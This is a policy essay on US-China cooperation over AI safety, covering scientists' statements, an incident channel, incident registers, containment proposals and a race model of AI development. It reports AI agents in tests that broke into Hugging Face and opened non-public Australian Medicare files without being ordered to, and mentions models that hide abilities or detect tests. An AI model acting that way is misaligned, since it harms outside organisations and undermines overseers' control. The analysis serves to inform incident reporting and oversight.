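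Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the London statement. The signatories expected that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal capacity would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on the level of capability at which a model must be tested before release, and to set it in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They said the United States and China had a special responsibility for coordination.

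Attacks that benefit neither government are a shrewd subject for a joint statement. The signatories were right about how well AI systems can find and exploit security flaws, but wrong about which danger would come first. They described cyberattacks by people as the immediate threat and listed loss of control among the broader risks still ahead. Three months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which no malicious person had ordered.

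### An agenda for research

Scientists from competing companies and countries find it easier to agree on what to study than on what governments should do. Singapore's government has used this to attract people who might hesitate to sign an IDAIS statement. It held meetings on research priorities in April 2025 and on 18 and 19 May 2026. The second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which is, in its own words, "not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, all in an individual capacity.

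The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. In 2026 the contributors made society's resilience a separate fourth area, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, illustrate the change. The contributors estimated that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Users can remove many of their safeguards, and developers cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The contributors therefore wanted research on filtering dangerous material out of training data, currently the hardest safeguard to remove. They also wanted research on defences that work even if the filter fails, such as worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

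A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents and compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one. "Least privilege", for instance, means an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. "Interruptibility" means people can stop an agent while it is running. The evidence behind the principles varies, and the contributors regard the behaviour of many agents working together as an open research problem.

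The argument for sharing such work is that competitors lose little by it. If an American laboratory publishes a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities during a test, a Chinese laboratory can use it without catching up commercially. The contributors excluded sensitive intellectual property from this argument, but some safety research is hard to separate from it, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. They also acknowledged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More research won't prevent similar incidents unless developers are given a reason to use it.

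### Chinese scientists and their government

The China AI Safety and Development Association is stronger evidence that scientists can influence a government than any single statement. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have all signed IDAIS statements. They launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

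*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. In 2023 prominent Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made the subject more respectable in China. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, well-connected experts in China built a body that could talk to them. No treaty required them to do so, and it was foreign contacts and local advocates who had brought the idea to a very different political system.

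The association is a network of existing institutions, among them Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Fu Ying said in Paris that the network has government support and lets many institutions take part and share information, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Singer and colleagues suggest that it also spares the government from picking a winner among rival institutions. Some members test models, but in mid-2025 the association itself did not appear set up to do so. Its main job then was to represent China abroad.

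That limits how much influence we can infer from the association's existence. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth came first at home. They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of whether China's leaders took AI safety seriously. The results were mixed. *Special Edition*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, reported that the association held the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. But it was unclear how officials would carry out the safety proposals in the government's action plan.

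China's scientific societies work even more closely with the state. Sixteen of them issued a joint initiative on AI governance on 13 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). All belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body, which organised the drafting. In the Chinese text, the societies ask researchers to make human well-being their basic guide, respect countries' different social systems and paths of development, and publicise uses of AI that other places can copy. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* adds that the societies want to supply evidence for rules, help set standards, train specialists and keep up exchanges with other countries.

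Unlike the IDAIS signatories, the societies begin by praising their own government's policy, and they give scientists a supporting role in it. Their initiative could still be useful, because specialists who write standards for a living tend to belong to such societies, and few of them attend meetings like the one in Venice.

### The panel at the US Capitol

On the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), Senator Sanders held a panel that presented American and Chinese concerns about AI to an American political audience. The panel lasted about 75 minutes, and the Chinese speakers joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal appeared with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute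 of AI Safety and Governance.

Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Xue proposed starting with safety, where interests overlap, including through "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers would recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together. Zeng wanted scientists to stay independent and tell the truth "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit". He also thought consensus alone was no longer enough, and asked for measures that engineers could carry out.

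Being unofficial did little to protect the event from political criticism. Before it took place, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Bessent also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard, Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reported. By September, Bessent was describing how American and Chinese officials would compare their tests. The panel probably did not change his mind, since within about a week of it the press reported that both governments were already considering AI for the agenda of a May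 summit.

Technical claims are also hard to check during a live panel. Zeng told Sanders that it might be impossible to prove mathematically that an AI system is completely safe, and cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, and the London signatories recommended this kind of proof for critical software. Zeng may be right about large AI models for other reasons, but a senator could hardly be expected to notice that Turing's proof doesn't establish the claim. The International AI Safety Report has reviewers to catch such problems.

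### What a larger role would mean

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that the Capitol panellists wanted American and Chinese scientists to set global safety standards together. On 11 May, before Trump and Xi met, Sanders asked them to let leading scientists share technical information and develop red lines (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Both proposals would add to scientists' existing work advising governments.

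Scientists could start by drafting standards. For the principle that people must be able to stop an AI agent, for example, scientists from several countries would have to define how quickly it must stop, whether copies of it must stop too, and how a tester can tell that it has stopped. Then two laboratories, say one in Shanghai and one in California, could run the same test on the same openly available model and compare results. If the results differ, the standard is too vague to use in a law. This work doesn't require access to secret models, and governments could choose whether to adopt the finished text.

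Giving scientists seats in official talks would be a bigger change. Governments did something similar in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and some of their allies sent experts to Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. In less than two months the experts agreed on a network of about 180 monitoring posts, and political negotiations began that autumn. But new American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had assumed, and the two sides argued about it for years. A similar group for AI would need permission to revise its findings often, because AI changes much faster than seismology.

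An official seat also has a drawback, because a scientist in a national delegation has instructions and can no longer suggest an idea that her government could disown. Governments would do better to attach a technical group to the US-China dialogue and keep meetings such as IDAIS outside it.

### Objections to relying on scientists

The signatories select themselves, so a list of names is almost no evidence of how common a view is. People who think the risks are exaggerated are unlikely to travel to Venice to sign a warning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest in computer science) with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign any of the first four statements. If only 1 per cent of a field's 5,000 researchers agreed with a draft, the organisers could still find 50 people to sign it, more than signed any of those four statements.

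The circle of participants is also small. Four of the 31 people who signed in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the meeting. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement, so agreement between the Consensus and the IDAIS statements is weak evidence that either is right. The signatures do show that eminent scientists in both countries can sign the same text, which nobody could take for granted in 2023. Governments that want to know what most researchers think would learn more from a survey or from the International AI Safety Report, which records disagreements.

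Xu and Sun found in 2024 that most participants in unofficial talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, and that few technical experts or people from industry attended. They expected scientists to make the discussions less political and less alarmist. IDAIS and the Singapore meetings have since brought in many technical experts, but Xu and Sun were too hopeful about the tone, since the Ditchley signatories had already written that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

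Scientists may also be unable to contradict their governments. Fox News pointed out before the Capitol panel that Xue chairs a committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to it. These connections are a reason for caution, but they also make both men worth talking to, because officials in Beijing listen to them. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. Chinese scientists seem to have some freedom to get ahead of official policy on safety, since several signed warnings about loss of control well before their government backed a safety body, but it would be unwise to expect the same frankness about military AI. Western participants have loyalties too, especially those who work for an AI company and own shares in it.

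Scientists have no special authority over political choices. "Science can inform us, but humans must decide", Guterres told the New Delhi summit, according to Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026). The demand at Ditchley Park that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety was a judgement about priorities that no experiment could settle. A rule that delays a model's release also requires such a judgement. Scientists can estimate how many dangerous models a test would catch and how many harmless ones it would hold up. But people whom voters, or at least governments, can hold responsible should decide whether a hospital should wait three months for a useful system to avoid a small chance of a disaster.

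## Warning other governments: incident channels and incident registers

Governments could take years to negotiate a rule that delays dangerous models. They can start much sooner to tell each other when an AI system has done something dangerous, and there are two quite different ways to do this.

An incident channel is a direct line that one government can use to tell another about a serious AI incident. Its main purpose is to stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack, so the message has to arrive within hours and is often incomplete. The message is also private, so other countries can't learn from it. An incident register is a shared record of AI incidents that helps others avoid similar ones, and it becomes more useful as more people read it. Its entries have to be accurate and can wait for weeks while engineers find out what happened, so a register is too slow for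 a crisis.

### What the nuclear powers built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and it began working on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which reduced misunderstandings and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

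The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin over the line that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt.

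The 1963 agreement did not specify when either side had to use the line. In 1971 the two governments partly addressed this by promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The promise covered unexplained incidents, so a government had to send a warning even before it knew the cause.

The model for civilian accidents is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it for more than two days, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation first. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's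 safety. The state must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must then send further details and answer questions. Each member names a contact point that is available day and night.

The convention works partly because radiation is hard to hide. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no country admitted to the release. The duty to notify had failed, but other countries still knew that a release had happened. An AI agent that enters a foreign computer may leave traces only on the victim's and the developer's machines, so a government could more easily keep the incident secret.

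### From detection to assurance

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the control system of a Chinese water utility without anyone ordering it to. A working channel would have to take the two governments through six steps.

The first is detection. The company may notice the incident in its records of the agent's actions, or the utility may notice that something is wrong. If the company notices, it still has to tell Washington, and the "expertise-authority gap" that Xiao described between companies and governments matters here.

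Investigators next have to attribute the incident, by finding out which system caused it and then whether anyone directed that system to. Network records may lead Chinese investigators to the company's servers, but only the company's own records of the agent's instructions can show that no person ordered an intrusion. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Attribution may take weeks, so a channel needs something like the 1971 promise to report unexplained events.

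Someone in Washington must then decide whether the event meets the threshold for a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Xiao's list of subjects for a channel ranges from large failures in critical infrastructure to "unexpected frontier model behavior". Developers see unexpected behaviour all the time, so readers would soon stop paying attention to a channel that reported all of it. The nuclear convention suggests a narrower test, under which a government would give notice when an AI system has affected, or may affect, computers in the other country whose failure could endanger people. That test would cover the water utility case but not a chatbot that insults a customer in Shanghai.

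The message can be short. The other government needs to know when the event began, which systems it affected, whether the agent is still running, what the sender has done to stop it and whom to call. It doesn't need to know the model's design or how the agent got in. The message also has to reach the people who would otherwise react to the event without it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

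The receiving government replies to confirm that it has the message and to ask its own questions. It may also need help. Xiao noted that an open-source model developed by Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped end the Hugging Face break-in. In the water utility case, Chinese engineers would want to know which machines to disconnect, and the American company might be the only one able to tell them quickly.

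Assurance is the hardest step, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. They expect Washington to report nine accidents in ten, and to send a false report of an accident after three attacks in ten. A message would then lower their estimate to 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent. A message that arrives before the utility has noticed anything is far more convincing, since few attackers would reveal an undetected attack. If the officials expect a false early report after only one attack in 20, their estimate falls to about 4 per cent.

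Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence. With the same numbers, the estimated chance of an attack rises to 82 per cent if no message comes. But if American companies tell their government about only half of their accidents, Washington can report at most 45 per cent of them, and silence should raise the Chinese estimate only to 46 per cent, hardly more than before. Officials in Beijing who overestimate what Washington knows could therefore mistake an accident that Washington has not heard about for an attack. A channel between governments can make a crisis worse unless developers have to report to their own governments first.

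### When nobody answers

Hotlines between the United States and China have failed before. The two countries' defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained that such hotlines rang for hours in empty rooms. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

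Regular meetings have broken down too. Under a 1998 agreement, Chinese and US officers meet to make encounters at sea and in the air safer. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Military contacts have since improved. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026 in Washington.

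In these cases the equipment worked, but Chinese leaders chose to withhold contact to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that safety arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China. That argument has some force for patrols in the South China Sea, where the two sides disagree about who should be there. It is weaker for a runaway AI agent, which would benefit neither government.

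An AI channel could still break down in the same way during a quarrel over Taiwan or computer chips. The two governments could reduce the risk by treating notices as routine. Operators of the Washington-Moscow line tested it every hour, often with passages from literature, so they knew that it worked and that somebody was there. A duty to acknowledge messages, which an official could do without political approval, would also be easier to honour than a duty to have a minister pick up the phone. Xiao proposed starting with designated contact points in the relevant agencies and formalising them later, which would also let a technical office answer while the leaders aren't speaking.

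### How Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. That November their presidents issued a statement about human control over nuclear weapons, but little else followed for two years.

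The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. The first session took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the session, which was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel that weekend.

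There are good reasons to attach the dialogue to the trade talks, which happen often and include senior officials. The commerce ministry also said that follow-up work would continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). But tariff negotiators would not be the ones handling an emergency such as a runaway AI agent, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks might lose their forum too.

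On 24 September, with Xi already in the country, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day the White House announced the dialogue and the channel. A channel for warnings is compatible with Trump's position because it doesn't limit what companies may build, which probably made it easier for him to accept.

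Each government published its own text:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Term for the technology | SI, which the leaders had agreed to use, according to the White House | AI |

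The similarities matter more than the difference in vocabulary. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported both the dialogue and the channel, so the Chinese public heard about the same two commitments as the American public. Neither text defined an incident or specified what a notice should contain. The two names could still cause trouble if American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected to hear about any AI system that failed badly.

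When asked on 28 September whether the arrangement would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest official description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording leaves out some likely cases. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know about it, and might not regard the downloaded copy as one of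 its models.

A week after the speech, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's summary also left out checks before release and human authority over important decisions, both of which were on Bessent's agenda. Governments may have reasons to keep telephone numbers and procedures secret, but a secret reporting threshold is harder to justify because the companies that must detect incidents need to know what to look for.

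### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Some news reports afterwards said the two had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), for example, attributed the claim to an interview Trump gave to the American broadcaster NBC.

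The quotations in that article support a weaker claim than its headline. Trump said that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". This falls short of an agreement to create any guardrails. The exact wording is also uncertain, because the quotations appear to have been translated into another language and back. For example, Ng quotes Trump on "a very lopsided relationship" in trade, while BigGo Finance has "a relationship that was very unbalanced".

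The closest thing to an official record is the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the State Council's website published the same day. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or the incident channel. Until either government publishes a text, Trump's remark, like Bessent's report of an agreement on military AI, is best treated as one participant's memory of a conversation.

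In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption to the article still gave the session's date only as November. It is unclear whether the session went ahead. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

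Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for now. Practising with invented cases would be a good start. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. If American and Chinese officials worked through ten such scenarios and each side separately wrote down which ones it would report, their disagreements would show where the reporting threshold needs more work.

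### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crews never heard about it.

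The American government responded in 1976 with a reporting system for near misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports, and staff remove the names and look for patterns. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system because people are reluctant to confess to an office that can punish them. The regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded.

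Aircraft accidents follow a separate procedure in nearly every country. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the states where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The investigation aims only to prevent further accidents, and the courts deal with blame separately.

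A register of AI incidents could use both methods. Developers would have to report serious events, such as an agent that enters an outside organisation's computers, and could report near misses in confidence. The comparison has limits, because a crashed aircraft can't be concealed and the same model of aircraft flies for decades, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. Lessons about how companies set up their tests last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour, which may go out of date quickly.

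### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of significant security incidents that should eventually become public.

Containment means preventing a system from acting outside its developers' test environment. The signatories wanted developers to begin by air-gapping frontier models, or running them under independent oversight on computers with no connection to outside networks. They asked organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments, but argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run.

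UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, which relays an Australian report, gives an earlier count of 350 scientists from 31 countries. One of the signatories, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said the incidents so far had been fairly minor but an attack on important infrastructure could be serious. He thought isolating the test environment from the internet could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. He considered the shared mechanism for information and oversight the key proposal and compared it to the independent investigation of air accidents.

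Air-gapping is the most immediately useful part of the letter, but it also has the clearest drawback. Many agents are meant to work on the internet, so a developer has to build an artificial copy of it to test them offline. Such copies are expensive and incomplete. The International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and an unconvincing copy could make this easier. The signatories partly addressed these problems by asking for isolation only at first. A developer could connect a model step by step after outsiders had examined the results.

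Having one body both keep the incident register and write the rules is a weakness. Aviation separates the two jobs because a company may hide its mistakes from whoever enforces the rules, and because an investigation may find that the rules were at fault. The second reason led the United States to make its accident investigators fully independent of the transport department in 1975. The scientists' body could still do both jobs if the register's staff had their own director and were barred from passing confidential reports to the people who set standards.

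LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. He may well be right about the cause, and Walsh's remark about the missing isolation also describes an engineering failure. But his argument is stronger against some of the signatories' wider fears than against their proposal, because aviation's registers were built to record engineering failures. It would count against an international body if developers could be relied on to fix such failures themselves, but several companies reported similar incidents in one summer, which is evidence that developers could not.

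By contrast, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, had told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

### What the EU and the OECD already collect

The AI Act gives Virkkunen's view some support. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns of its model's involvement: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The US-China channel has no such reporting duties or deadlines.

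However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents that prompted the scientists' letter largely happened during tests. The Act also does not require a company that reports to Brussels to tell other governments, such as those of Australia or Japan, and the public would not normally see the report. The Act is therefore closer to a one-way channel from companies to a regulator than to an international register.

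Since 2023 the OECD has run a public monitor that uses software to collect AI incidents from news articles around the world. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, count as hazards. In 2025 it published a common reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory, so that countries could compare what they collect.

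| | Who supplies the information | How fast | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Each government, about its own models | "Swiftly", with no published deadline | The other government |
| EU AI Act | Companies with models on the EU market | Two to fifteen days under the code | The AI Office and national authorities |
| OECD monitor | Journalists, through their articles | After publication | Everyone |
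| Register in the October letter | Companies | Not specified | The new body, later everyone |

The OECD's monitor cannot demand anything from companies, and it misses incidents that no journalist hears about. Its definitions and form would still save a new body a year or two of argument. If the EU put the reports it receives into the same form and removed confidential details, the two schemes together would come fairly close to the register the scientists want, at least for models on sale in Europe. A register that drew only on the G7's companies or only on WAICO's members would miss about half of frontier AI.

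### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The service publishes figures on the use of the national health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

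The US-China channel would have changed nothing, as Australia is not part of it. A similar line between Washington and Canberra probably would not have helped much either, because the two governments are close allies whose officials can already call each other at any hour. Any line between governments would have been useful only after somebody had noticed what the agent had done and passed it on.

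A duty like the one in the 1986 convention would have helped if OpenAI noticed the intrusion early. If the company had discovered it within a week and had been required to tell the American government at once, and that government had been required to tell Australia, the Australian government could have known before the end of June. It could then have closed the gap and checked for other intruders about ten weeks sooner. If OpenAI noticed only in September, the same duty would have saved a few days at most. In that case, the remedy is to require that agents' actions be reviewed while tests are still running.

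The threshold for sending a warning would also have mattered. Nobody was hurt, the service kept working and the agent apparently saw no patient records, so an official with a strict definition of "serious" could reasonably have decided to send nothing. The event would not have qualified under the narrow test suggested for the water utility. It would have counted as a near miss, so it belonged in a register whether or not it warranted a warning through an incident channel.

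The agent opened the Medicare files the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Other developers, and OpenAI's own safety staff, would have learned from a prompt entry in a confidential register that an agent in a test had reached outside systems. They might have tightened their test environments in time, as TWA's pilots might have flown higher if they had heard from United. This is far from certain, because the two events may have had different causes, and a company that has just found such a problem does not need a register to learn about it. Other governments would have gained more, because health ministries elsewhere run similar statistics services, and an entry in July could have led them to check theirs before the end of the summer.

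Strict containment would have made the largest difference, because an agent on a network with no outside connection could not have reached Australia and there would have been no incident to report.

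## Whether sharing information lowers the risk

Incident channels, registers and shared tests rest on the assumption that everyone is safer when governments know more about each other's AI. This is hard to dispute for a warning about a runaway agent, but less obvious for information about how advanced a rival's systems are, because a government that finds its rival close behind may cut precautions to stay ahead.

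*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. In the model, knowledge of the teams' capabilities generally made a disaster more likely. Later researchers changed some of the assumptions and reached conclusions more favourable to openness. Race models show only what follows from their assumptions, and there is little evidence from real races.

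### A race between two teams

A team's capability is how good it is at building AI, and its safety level is the share of precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the higher score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

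Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds if the other team wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability, that the leader is ahead by *D*, and that it chooses safety level *s*. The other team can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, which is then also roughly its payoff. It prefers to stay behind as long as

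(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win the race, which is *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried a level of 0.6, the other team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking but only 0.3 from waiting. With the same lead and enmity of 0.25, the teams mind losing less, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent, even though neither team has become better at building AI.

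### Why ignorance can be safer

To compare different states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues set each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more when *µ* is large.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. Lowering its safety level by a small amount *h* raises that chance by *h*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it also makes the AI riskier in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs *h*/2. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The formulas for two teams give these chances of disaster:

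| | *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams know both | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell when cutting corners would help it win. Whether public or private capabilities are safer depends on how much skill matters and how strong the enmity is between teams. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. When they are private, it comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if both teams are weak. Doubling *µ* roughly halves the chance of a close race but cuts the chance of two weak teams to about a quarter, so secrecy is safer when *µ* is large and skill matters a lot. With milder enmity and a small *µ*, openness is safer because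 a team that can see it is well ahead can take full precautions without losing its lead.

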